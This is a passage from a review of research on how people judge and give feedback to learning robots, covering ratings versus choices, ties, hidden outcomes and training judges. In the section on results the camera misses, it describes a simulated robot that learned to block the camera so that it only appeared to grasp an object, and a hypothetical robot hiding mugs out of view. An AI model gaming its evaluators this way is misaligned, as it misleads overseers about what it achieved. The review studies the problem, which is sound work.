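Participants in the driving and dog experiments were told what to expect. Someone who meets an unfamiliar robot has to guess, and may base that guess on things that have little to do with the robot's abilities.

In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) showed online participants two videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal, one twice as fast as the other. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how capable each robot was of 14 household jobs, such as doing laundry, preparing meals and looking after a pet. Doubling the speed raised the average rating only from 3.66 to 4.00. Participants noticed that the robot was faster, but some said it was still too slow, or that speed didn't affect its ability to do other jobs. The analysis covered only 14 people, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

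In a larger study, with 186 people in the analysis, the robot either fetched the meal or dropped it. It also either gave a warning ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), chatted to a person in the kitchen about a basketball game, did both or stayed silent. People rated physical ability at 5.30 for robots that fetched the meal and 4.04 for robots that dropped it. They also gave higher physical ability ratings to robots that spoke than to silent ones (4.74 versus 4.35), even though speech does not help a robot with physical tasks such as laundry.

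The effect of small talk depended on whether the robot succeeded. When it fetched the meal, the chatty robot scored higher than the one that gave warnings (5.59 against 5.18). When it dropped the meal, the chatty robot scored slightly lower (3.93 against 4.14). Participants' comments suggest that the conversation had raised their expectations, while the warnings had made the robot's limits clearer. People might therefore give a talkative mug robot too much credit until it drops something and too little afterward.

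These were ratings of ability, not feedback for training. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) measured feedback in a pilot study of 14 people, who pressed keys to praise or criticise recordings of a robot moving a soft toy. The researchers varied the eyes on the robot's screen face to make it look more or less cute. On average, people gave the cuter robot 2.65 times as much praise as criticism and the other 1.71 times as much, although half the recordings showed poor performance in both cases. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061). Even if it is real, people may have been kinder to the cuter robot because they liked it, not because of what they believed about its ability.

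The way a system is described also affects how people rate it, and using the system does not necessarily undo the effect. The best recent evidence concerns chatbots. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a language model but told some of them it was a stronger or weaker model than it was. Before using it, people who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The quality of people's work depended on the model they actually used, not on its description. These ratings were overall impressions, and someone comparing two short clips of a robot may rely less on what they have heard about it.

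### From one task to another

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns against judging a robot's ability at one task by its performance on another, such as assuming that a robot that grasps objects reliably will also hand them over safely. Similarly, a family that has watched its robot fold towels for a month may think it knows what the robot can do with mugs.

Seeing a robot do one task may have little effect on how people rate it for others. Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) tested this in virtual reality in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*. Twenty-six people spent three minutes on a spaceship with a robot that repaired damaged tubes on command, then moved to a warehouse with the same robot. They rated how capable it was of ten warehouse jobs and how much they trusted it with each. Another 25 people saw the robot only in the warehouse,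 where it stood still. The researchers expected the first group to rate the robot higher, but its median ratings out of 5 were almost the same as the second group's, at 3.60 versus 3.55 for capability and 3.40 versus 3.30 for trust.

The one clear exception was that people who had been on the spaceship trusted the robot more to fix broken equipment, with a median of 3.5 compared with 2. They had seen a welding tool come out of the robot's body there, while the robot in the warehouse showed no sign of having one. They seem to have learned a specific fact about the robot and applied it where it was relevant.

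The first robot's success on the spaceship may have had little effect on the warehouse ratings because people already expected robots to work. To test this, the researchers had 29 more people meet a faulty robot on the spaceship. It misheard a command, denied that a damaged tube was damaged, reported that its welder was stuck and announced a repair it had already finished. The warehouse ratings still hardly changed, and Law and colleagues conclude that the first robot's success had not simply matched people's existing expectations. However, the faults were mild and all occurred while people were learning the task, and the robot repaired the tube in the end. More serious faults might have had a larger effect.

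In Law and colleagues' third study, 52 people online watched the robot do one warehouse job and then rated its ability at another. They repeated this for four pairs of jobs and rated how similar the jobs in each pair were. Overall, people did not trust the robot more with a job that resembled the one they had seen. Trust rose with similarity for 12 people, fell for 23, and showed no relationship for 17. Law and colleagues take this as a sign that individuals reason in very different ways. But with only four pairs per person, chance alone would produce a mixture of rising and falling patterns.

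Earlier experiments by Soh and colleagues, which Law and colleagues review, did find that trust in a robot carried over to similar tasks and, after a success, to easier ones, but they kept the robot in the same setting. The evidence is too mixed to predict what a particular family will conclude about how a robot handles mugs after watching it handle towels, and software that assumed everyone makes the same inference would often be wrong.

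### How errors and competence change feedback

People also change the kind of feedback they give when a robot fails. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed 32 people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. The arm added the right ingredient in two videos, and in the other four it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip a cup, spilled onions or added dishwasher pods. For each video, people chose one kind of feedback, either a rating of good or bad or an instruction such as "move to left", and marked the part of the video it applied to.

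Participants mostly evaluated the successes and gave instructions after errors. They also spent longer on the errors and marked shorter stretches of video. Another 30 people typed comments instead. They wrote more when the robot had made a mistake but did not take significantly longer.

An interface with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons therefore doesn't let people give the kind of feedback they tend to prefer when something goes wrong. Some may use the buttons to give hints anyway, as Sophie's teachers did. The error with the dishwasher pods was a partial exception, since more people chose evaluation for it than for the other errors. One participant explained that the robot's movements were not the problem and that it was "more like not knowing a concept", which is hard to teach with a series of movements.

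A robot's competence also affects how people correct it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm try to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and to push the arm to the right place whenever they thought it necessary. Each person supervised 64 attempts. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the people and 25% for the other half.

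Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the better robot and overlook its mistakes, but people stepped in more readily with the better robot than with the worse one. They failed to correct 2.8% of the better robot's coming failures, compared with 11.3% of the worse robot's. They also interrupted 9.8% of the attempts in which the better robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the worse one. The researchers suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt, much as people rewarded the bad dog for a mediocre step. People may also have missed more of the worse robot's failures because they got tired, since it was heading for failure 48 times and the better robot only 16. However, they missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, which is the opposite of what tiredness would produce.

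These results may not apply to people who judge a robot only by pressing a button. But some learning systems treat no correction as approval. At the rates above, each person who supervised the worse robot left about five failures uncorrected, and such a system would have learned from them as if they were good.

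## Which robot behaviour people judge badly

A judge who knows a robot well can still give a wrong label, because some behaviour is hard to assess from a short clip. Early in training, the mug robot places one mug and drops another, so the better clip is easy to pick. Later, both mugs reach the shelf, and the judge has to decide which movement was slightly steadier.

### Clips that look almost the same

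*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) followed a crowd of judges through this change. Some 2,000 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements of a simulated two-legged walker that was learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips after reading a description of success. They could pick a clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the software used the majority's answer as the label.

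The researchers collected labels in ten rounds, the last one 190,000 steps into training. The walker then trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels. Other walkers learned from a synthetic labeller that always picked the clip with the higher total under a hand-written reward. Each walker's score is the hand-written reward it earned divided by what a walker trained directly on that reward earned, so a score of 1 means the two did equally well.

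| Task | After one round: crowd | After one round: synthetic | During the ten rounds: crowd | During the ten rounds: synthetic | After the last round: crowd | After the last round: synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The crowd did better at the start, when both kinds of labeller judged the same clips and the walker was mostly flailing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this is because people often called a tie between two bad clips, while the synthetic labeller always picked a winner.

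The Bradley–Terry formula shows why forcing a choice could matter. Suppose the fitted returns of two flailing clips differ by 0.1, which gives the better one a 52.5% chance of winning. A label that names it the winner pushes the two returns further apart with a strength of 1 − 0.525 = 0.475. A tie pulls them together with a strength of 0.525 − 0.5 = 0.025. The forced choice therefore changes the reward model 19 times as much, over a difference that hardly matters. This fits the simulations by Lee and colleagues, in which labellers that called ties could train a better walking robot than one that always chose correctly.

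After the last round, the crowd's walkers fell behind, especially at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are worse at guiding a robot once its behaviour is close to the goal. Their evidence is mixed. In the final rounds, the crowd's labels matched the synthetic ones less often for walking, but slightly more often for standing, where the performance gap was largest. The crowd's walkers had also kept up while new labels were arriving. The gap opened when the labels stopped and the walkers went on to behaviour nobody had judged, so it partly reflects how well the fitted reward carried over to new situations. Ties may have done harm at this stage, because a tie between two good clips trains the software to ignore the difference the walker needs to learn next. That could apply to walking and running, where ties were still common in the last round, but it is a poor explanation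 for standing, where they had become rarer.

### Wrong by whose standard

In these results, a label is "correct" if it agrees with the hand-written reward. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the walking reward from the same set of tasks. The standing part of that reward gives three quarters of the weight to the torso's height and one quarter to how upright it is. For standing, a walker with a perfectly upright torso earns 1 per step if its torso is at 1.2 metres and about 0.83 if it is at 1.0 metre. Someone asked which of the two is standing better could reasonably call it a tie.

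The reward formula can also give high scores to the wrong behaviour. Metcalf and colleagues used the crowd's labels to train a walker to walk, but noticed that it was running, since both its feet left the ground at once. The formula does not penalise running, because any speed above the target earns full marks. The walker's score of 0.80 therefore overstates how well it learned to walk.

Low agreement between the two sets of labels also doesn't necessarily mean that one is worse for training. After the first round, the crowd agreed with the synthetic labeller on only 58% of the running clips, yet walkers trained on the two sets of labels performed equally well. Some of the mismatches were ties, which the crowd could choose but the synthetic labeller could not.

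Agreement between judges was no better a guide. The researchers measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, just before the crowd's walkers fell behind. When the researchers trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the score for walking was 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 random pairs and 0.49 for the 100 with the least agreement. The pattern for standing was similar, but for running the pairs with the most agreement did about as well as random ones.

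People probably agree most on the obvious pairs, so a family that kept only its unanimous labels might throw away the most useful ones.

### Results the camera misses

Watching carefully does not help if the important part of the behaviour is out of sight. OpenAI describes the best-known example in its 2017 account of the work by Christiano and colleagues. A simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to see depth.

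The judges made an understandable mistake, and training reinforced the behaviour they had wrongly approved. Any robot that learns from human approval will tend to exploit what judges can't see on camera. Adding more judges with the same camera angle would not have helped.

A judge who knows the robot can sometimes make up for a poor view. Suppose the mug robot can put a mug on an open part of the shelf, where it breaks one mug in ten, or behind a cereal box, where it breaks four in ten. The camera cannot see behind the box. An intact mug on the shelf is worth 2 and a broken one −3, so the open spot is worth 1.5 on average and the hidden spot 0. The table uses the Bradley–Terry formula to show how often each of two judges would prefer a clip of the hidden spot to a clip of the open one.

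| What the judge assumes about the hidden mug | Value given to the hidden spot | Chance of preferring it when the open mug survives | Chance of preferring it when the open mug breaks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is intact, since no damage is visible | 2 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| It breaks four times in ten | 0 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The first judge will train the robot to put its mugs behind the box, where the camera doesn't show them. The second judge has no better view but knows how often the robot fails there, and so will train it to use the open shelf. Teaching judges about the robot could therefore help, though moving the camera would probably be easier.

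The robot's own measurements can also fill in what a video leaves out. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated scenes from real robot videos and asked Gemini, a Google model, to score how far each robot had got with its task. Gemini's scores were closer to people's when it received the positions of the robot and the objects as well as images. The people had also judged from video, so the result mostly shows that Gemini has trouble reading positions from pictures, and is little evidence of what people miss. But the same kind of data would have revealed the false grasp, because an object the robot isn't holding stays where it is when the hand moves away.

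Even a clearly visible result can mislead if the robot achieved it by luck. In one set of scenes, Gemini gave credit to a robot model called Octo for slowly lowering its arm onto the workbench, where the target object happened to be in the way. A person who judges only whether the robot reached the object would make the same mistake.

### When people prefer the lower score

People sometimes choose the clip with the lower score even when they can see everything relevant. Cao and colleagues had five volunteers compare clips of a simulated arm learning to open a window, with each clip's total reward shown above the video to help with close calls. They report that when the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect, most of the volunteers chose the other one. They give an example of such a pair but do not report how often these pairs came up.

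The volunteers may not have been wrong. The reward for this task depends only on how far the window has moved and how close the hand is to the handle, so a hand that jerks about next to the handle scores higher than one that approaches smoothly from further away. If the robot's owners only want the window open, the score is a fair guide and the volunteers were distracted by how the robot moved. But if the robot will be working next to people, its owners may care about the jerking, and then the score is wrong to ignore it.

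A clearer case is *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), where the goal was to make a simulated humanoid jump the way a person does. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote six candidate reward functions, and the software trained a humanoid on each. A volunteer watched videos of the results and picked the best and the worst. GPT-4o used these choices to write six more functions, and the process repeated for several rounds.

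Without human choices, the humanoid usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. That got it off the ground, which was the minimum requirement for a jump. In the first round, the volunteer rejected this behaviour and chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the later rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping.

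The volunteer's first choice was the more promising attempt at the goal, a human-like jump, although a score for height would have counted it as a mistake. In a final test, 17 of 20 other people preferred the resulting jump to one that GPT-4o had picked from 30 candidates. If people had no preference, a split that uneven would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Everyone compared the same two videos, so the vote is strong evidence about those two jumps but much weaker evidence about the methods that produced them.

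The researchers also tried tasks in which the score itself was the goal, such as running as fast as possible. They compared people's choices with those of a program that always picked the candidate with the best score. The program got better final results on four of the five harder tasks, as expected, since the researchers graded the results by the same score. Only one of these leads was clearly larger than the variation between runs. In that task, a robot hand had to turn an object to a series of target angles, and the program's choices led to a score of 13.2, compared with 10.7 for people's. The score counted a turn as successful only if the object came very close to the target angle, which is hard to judge from a video.

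### Costs that nobody can see

Force and wear are harder to judge than either of these cases. A person can at least try to estimate an angle from a video, but not how hard a motor is straining. Christiano and colleagues dropped the force penalty from their tasks for this reason, but a family can't ignore force if their robot wears out in a year.

One solution is to have an engineer write the part of the reward that people can't see, since the robot can measure its own motor forces, and to learn the rest from human judgements. The system that Cao and colleagues built has a suitable structure. For situation $s$ and action $a$, the reward is

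$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a),$$

where $r^0$ is a rough reward available before training and $r'$ is a correction, between −1 and 1, that the software learns from preference labels. In their experiments, $r^0$ described visible things, such as the distance from the hand to the object, so its use for force is untested there.

Adding a simple written reward made training much more tolerant of wrong labels. When the researchers flipped 10% of the synthetic labels in a simulated button-pressing task, the added reward raised an existing method's success rate from 16% to 99%. With 15% of labels flipped, it raised the rate from 2% to 46%.

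But the learned correction can also outweigh what the engineer wrote. In another test, the researchers reversed the written part of the reward, so that it rewarded the robot for staying away from the button. The robot still learned to press the button every time, because the correction learned from people's labels outweighed the written part. In the same way, if people consistently prefer fast movements because they look competent, the correction may cancel much of a useful penalty for force. An engineer who wants to protect the motors would therefore have to add the penalty where the labels can't affect it, for example after the software has learned the correction.

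### Scores or thumbs

How well people judge a robot also depends on the kind of rating they are asked to give. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), 90 people recruited online watched clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of them rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Each clip lasted three seconds and showed a single movement of 4 to 5 centimetres. There were 200 clips, but the second hundred repeated the first. Nobody told the participants about the repeat, and three robot experts who tried the study beforehand hadn't noticed it.

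People who used thumbs gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of clips. People who used scores repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that scores are about as consistent as thumbs if small mismatches don't matter. Two points is a generous allowance on this scale, but someone who picked scores at random would meet it only about 40% of the time, while someone who picked thumbs at random would repeat their answer half the time.

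The self-agreement rate for thumbs, 0.763, is low for such a simple task. If every press had the same independent chance $p$ of being right, a person would agree with themselves with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this equal to 0.763 gives $p \approx 0.86$, so about one press in seven was wrong. This estimate leaves out errors from false beliefs, because a person would repeat those errors and still agree with themselves.

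Some of the inconsistency was systematic. Between the two halves of the study, 48 people became noticeably more generous and 26 became harsher, even though the clips were identical. The change in answers was statistically significant for 27 of the 45 people who gave scores and 15 of the 45 who used thumbs. People also used the scale very differently from one another. On average, a person's answers differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the scores group and 58% of the others in the thumbs group.

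To see whether these problems affected training, the researchers used each person's feedback to train a separate copy of the robot with TAMER, the method that learns to predict approval. Performance could range from −50 to 14. Robots trained on raw scores did about one point worse than those trained on thumbs feedback. The researchers then processed the scores with a filter called STEADY, which sorts a person's scores into a good group and a bad group, placing each new score in whichever group keeps the two furthest apart. It then gives more weight to scores that are far from the other group. With this filter, robots trained on scores did 4.2 points better than those trained on thumbs feedback. The scores contained information that the thumbs feedback lacked, but TAMER could use it only after the filter had accounted for how each person used the scale.

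### Stars or choices

People don't need a rating scale when they choose between two attempts. In *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues compared this method with star ratings on a real robot. Thirty people with little experience of robots taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. One group gave each attempt one to five stars, while the other chose the better of two attempts. Teaching stopped after five catches in a row or 80 attempts.

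The two groups used different learning methods. When people gave stars, the robot made ten attempts, each a slight variation on its current movement, and then averaged them, giving more weight to those with more stars. When people chose between two movements, the robot adopted the preferred one after every pair. One method might have produced better results regardless of who was judging. To check this, the researchers ran both methods again with cameras that measured how close the ball came to the cup.

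| | Stars | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts until the first catch, people judging | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| Share of attempts that were catches, people judging | 18% | 30% |
| Attempts until the first catch, cameras judging | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Share of attempts that were catches, cameras judging | 25% | 19% |

Choices worked better than star ratings on both share of catches and first catches when people provided the judgments. When the judgments came from cameras instead, the method designed for star ratings had the higher share of catches, and the difference in first catches was not significant. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people are much better at choosing than at rating.

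The follow-up shows that the choice-based method is not simply better. However, the cameras gave the other method exact distances, while people could give it only five levels. The coarse scale may therefore explain some of the star group's disadvantage, and cameras limited to five stars might have done worse too.

Interviews suggest that shifting standards also played a part. Many people in the star group said they gave five stars for touching the cup at first, but only for a catch once the robot had managed one. Nobody in the other group reported changing strategy. A stricter standard can leave the robot with nothing to learn from. If all ten attempts miss and each gets one star, they all count equally in the weighted average, even though one may have hit the rim and another missed by the length of the string. A person choosing between the two would still pick the one that hit the rim.

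Ten people in the group that chose between attempts thought they had made mistakes, and some said the movements were too similar to tell apart. The group replayed attempts more often than the star group did, which may have made its judgements more careful. In questionnaires, the two groups rated the task about equally demanding and the robot about equally successful. People who are teaching a robot badly may therefore not realise that another kind of question would work better.

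### Asking for a reason

Judges may also be more accurate if they have to write down what they saw. Jangir and colleagues collected 8,749 comparisons from online workers, who watched two robots attempt the same task in one of the simulated scenes and had to describe what each robot had done before choosing between them. The researchers report that this requirement made the answers more accurate, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible, since it is hard to describe a clip without watching it. The requirement may also have driven away people who wanted to click through quickly, in which case accuracy rose more because those people left than because anyone judged better.

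These comparisons were used to rank six robot models, and a ranking can tolerate more mistaken judgments than training can. Six models make 15 pairings, so each pairing received nearly 600 comparisons on average. If people preferred one model to another 55% of the time, that many comparisons would put the preferred model ahead about 99% of the time. Gemini's scores, which also drew on the positions of the robot and the objects, put the six models in the same order, so the crowd was probably responding to real progress on the tasks. Averaging helps much less in training, because each pair of clips usually receives a single label.

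The workers also had to pass a quiz by judging at least eight out of ten pairs of videos correctly. The researchers had chosen pairs with an obvious winner, so the quiz could screen out people who were careless or had misunderstood the task, but not those who would misjudge closely matched pairs.

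## Whether experience or training makes people better judges

If judges need to prepare, they can study what earns a reward in the task, what the robot can do, or how the algorithm uses feedback. Learning about one of these may not help with the others.

How the algorithm uses feedback is probably the hardest of these to learn by watching. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, note that people who teach robots often have no formal training in how robots learn, so they infer it from what the robot does. In three of the 20 studies they reviewed, a robot's scripted behaviour made it seem to be adapting. People exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it learn, although nothing they did had any lasting effect on it. People can also miss real learning, because a robot may update its policy after every step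 but its teacher will notice only changes that are large enough to see.

### What experience is worth

Few studies have measured whether experienced people give better feedback. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 that trained a robot with feedback from real people and measured effects on both the people and the robot. Only four accounted for user experience and learning effects, and half of the 20 had fewer than 25 participants.

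In the most direct test, *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot as it played the card game Set. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, and the player looks for three cards that, on each of these features, are either all the same or all different. Every board had 12 cards and only one right answer. The robot pointed at three cards, the person scored the choice from 1 to 10, and the robot tried again until it was right. The researchers had fixed the robot's choices in advance, and each person gave 34 scores.

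Nobody told people how much credit to give for a wrong answer. They could sensibly count how many of the three cards belonged to the right answer, or how many of the four features satisfied the rules. Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula combining the two counts to each person's scores. Nine people gave credit only for correct cards, seven only for correct features, and 20 for both. On average, the formulas explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores.

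The researchers then used each person's formula to score 10 million random boards of eight cards and trained a separate neural network on those scores. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the right answer 62.9% of the time on average, with a range from 3.2% to 100%. Eight cards allow 56 choices of three, so guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time. The worst network had learned almost nothing, even though the formula behind its training scores was perfectly consistent.

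The right answer scores highest under either count, so a difference in goals probably doesn't explain the failures. More likely, one count is harder to learn than the other. A network can check the rules by looking only at the three chosen cards, but to count how many of them belong to the right answer, it first has to find that answer. People could count the correct cards only because the researchers had highlighted the answer on their screens. Before seeing the answer, they had tried each board themselves and failed to solve 60% of them within a minute.

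Experience made no significant difference to how well the networks did, whether it was familiarity with machine learning (p = 0.13), familiarity with AI (p = 0.25) or having played Set before (p = 0.27). But only 12 people said they knew machine learning well or fairly well, and comparing them with the other 24 could easily have missed a real effect. The test statistic implies that a random person from the better-performing group would have a better network than a random person from the other group about 65% of the time. The paper does not report which group did better. The crash videos had an effect of about the same size on driving preferences, and it was significant with 46 people in each group.

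Set also gives experience little chance to help. Everyone could see the right answer, so seasoned players had no advantage in recognising it. The robot only pointed at cards, so nobody needed to know what its body could do. People familiar with machine learning would not necessarily know how this particular network would use the scores, and nobody taught them. The study is better evidence that reasonable people can score the same behaviour in ways that train very different machines.

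Experience with robots may have helped people judge a little better in a study where the robot did more than point. For *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 passers-by in a university atrium and showed them simulated robot arms assembling nuts and preparing coffee. The robot paused every 30 actions, and people had five seconds to choose one of five faces, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied. They had already answered questions about their trust in robots, experience with them, education, teaching and personality.

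The researchers counted a rating as accurate if it matched the robot's reward in being positive, neutral or negative. By this measure, people were right 52% of the time on average, and the best of them were right 74.5% of the time. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.25 with robot experience and 0.16 with educational background, while teaching experience and trust in robots were more weakly correlated with it. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. With 46 participants, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong nearly one time in ten.

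The standard of accuracy may also have favoured experienced people. It used rewards that software had derived from expert demonstrations, so a movement that worked but looked unlike an expert's could get a low reward. People who have worked with robot arms may agree with these rewards because they expect the same movements, even if other movements are also good.

Personal traits were more useful for predicting what someone would answer than whether they would be right. A model given only the robot's reward correctly predicted people's ratings on the five-point scale 32.6% of the time. When Fang and colleagues added the questionnaire answers, this rose to 55.8%. Accuracy at predicting only whether a rating was positive or negative rose from 79.4% to 87.0%. Software could use such predictions to adjust for how generous or strict a judge is. However, the researchers split the ratings at random,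 so the same people appeared in both the training and test data. With about 100 ratings from each person, the model could have used the questionnaire answers to identify individuals and learn their rating habits. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model could predict a stranger's ratings from their education or personality.

### Teaching people what to reward

Training can be more specific than experience. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) taught people to score the movements of a small robot arm that had to reach a target point. Twenty novices took part, half of them with guidance. On a screen, each person saw a dot for the arm's position and an arrow for its next movement, and used a slider to give that movement a reward. They gave eight rewards in each test, the minimum the software needed to work out the eight unknown numbers in its value function.

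The researchers had already chosen the ideal reward. If $d$ is the arm's distance from the target before the movement and $m$ is the length of the movement, both in millimetres, it is

$$-0.01\,(d^2 + m^2).$$

The penalty on $m$ is counterintuitive because it applies even to movement straight to the target. It is meant to keep the arm's path smooth and prevent damage. The table gives the rewards, without discounting, for an arm that starts 70 millimetres away.

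| What the arm does | First step | Second step | Total after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | −49 | −49 | −98 |
| Jumps 70 mm to the target | −98 | 0 | −98 |
| Makes two 35 mm movements | −61.3 | −24.5 | −85.8 |

The jump scores twice as badly as staying still on the first step, although it ends at the target. It is still better in the long run, because an arm that stays still loses another 49 points at every step. Two shorter movements are better than either. The person giving rewards doesn't need to work this out, because the algorithm adds up the later rewards itself. If they gave extra credit for heading towards the target, as most people naturally would, the algorithm would count that benefit twice. The guidance about what the task rewards therefore also taught people something about how the algorithm uses their numbers.

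Training had five phases, and in each one a blue bar showed the guided group the ideal reward beside their own. People began with movements of the same length towards the target from points equally far away, which all deserve the same reward. In the second phase, the direction of the movement changed but the reward stayed the same. In the third, the arm started further and further from the target, so the rewards fell. In the fourth, the movements became longer, and the rewards fell again. The last example in that phase was a jump that landed on the target and earned −100, the lowest reward. The final phase mixed random positions and movements. The control group did the same exercises without the blue bar.

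Afterwards, the guided group's rewards were 83% closer to the ideal than before. Robots that learned from these rewards followed the ideal path with 89% less error (p = 0.013). The control group did not change significantly on any measure, so practice without the right answers seems to have taught people little.

Sun and colleagues also tested everyone on a task that the training had not covered, in which the arm had to reach a line instead of a point. The guided group's rewards were 64% closer to the ideal than before training. The robot's path error fell by 70%. The paper's abstract presents this drop as an effect of the training, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The researchers suggest that several policies earn the same total reward on this task, which would make the robot's path a poor measure of how well people taught it. Even if so, it remains uncertain whether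 the training helped robots learn the new task.

The statistics also make the improvement in people's rewards look more certain than it is. The paper reports p-values of about $10^{-13}$ for the trained task and $5 \times 10^{-9}$ for the new one. The test it used cannot produce such small values from ten people measured twice, so the calculation probably treated each person's eight rewards as independent. The paper also tests each group's change separately and reports no test of whether the guided group improved more than the control group. Still, the guided group's errors fell by 83% and 64%, which are large improvements, and practice alone is unlikely to explain them because the control group did not improve.

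However, the new task was similar to the earlier one. Its ideal reward penalises long movements in exactly the same way and ignores their direction, so people only had to replace the distance to a point with the distance to a line. A family that learned to score reaching movements might not know how to score a grasp.

Such training could cover the penalty on long movements, for example, because the robot's maker knows which movements strain the motors and could teach judges to mark them down. The maker could not teach a family where its mugs belong, because only the family knows that.

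### Lessons that last

The reward study had no follow-up session, so it isn't known how long the skill lasts. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024), an earlier study from the same laboratory, tested training for people who demonstrate tasks to robots. Training improved novices' demonstrations by about 79% on simple movements they had practised and 64% on new ones, as measured by the accuracy of what the robot learned.

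The newest study, *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026), first tested which demonstrations a robot learns from best. In simulation, a program demonstrated grasping and peg insertion in several ways, and every demonstration succeeded. But when the path, the angle of contact or the timing varied from one demonstration to the next, the trained robot's success rate was 70 percentage points lower on average. The consistency of the demonstrations mattered as well as their success, much as it mattered in the card game whether a network could easily learn a person's way of giving credit.

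Twenty novices practised picking up a block by hand while a headset showed them a virtual robot gripper. For half of them, the headset also showed a corridor to move through, the correct place to grip and a speed limit. The others practised the same number of times without these cues. The guided training was mainly about how the learning algorithm uses examples, since both groups could already pick up a block. After the cues were removed, robots that learned from the guided group had success rates 63 percentage points higher on blocks and 55 points higher on a longer task.

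Everyone returned two months later and demonstrated new tasks without a refresher. The guided group's robots were still ahead, by 24 points when they had to reach round an obstacle and by 39 points on average when they had to pick up fruit. This is good evidence that a short course can have a lasting effect on how well people teach robots, but it doesn't necessarily apply to judges. Moving your hand smoothly along a familiar path is a physical skill, and people may forget a scoring rule sooner.

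### Teaching people the algorithm's rule

When people don't choose between clips by the rule that the software assumes, its developer can change the assumption or try to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach with a video game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination. The player loses one point for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gains one point for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Everyone learned these scores and drove the van before judging, so they knew what the task rewarded and what the van could do. The experiments varied only how people turned this knowledge into a choice.

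The two rules were partial return and regret. Suppose in one clip the van collects a coin but ends up six moves further from the destination than in the other. Partial return ranks the clip with the coin higher, and regret ranks the other higher because the six extra moves will lose more reward than the coin added.

In one experiment, the researchers showed people each clip's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. In another, they taught people to use one of these measures. Those who learned partial return worked out the "score so far" for several clips, and those who learned regret worked out the "biggest possible final score". Both groups then judged 18 practice pairs, with corrections on the last 12, before judging 50 pairs on a new map. A third experiment changed only the question, from which path people preferred to which had "better immediate outcomes" (to encourage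 partial return) or which reflected "better decision-making" (to encourage regret).

The table shows how often people's choices agreed with each rule, in per cent. The control groups received no display, lesson or special question.

| Method | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed statistics | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
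| Taught rule, same game | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Taught rule, new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Reworded question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect on both rules, but only someone who already knows the reward function can calculate them, and that person doesn't need judges. Cao and colleagues found with their window-opening arm that people don't always follow a displayed number, but in the delivery game the score was the goal.

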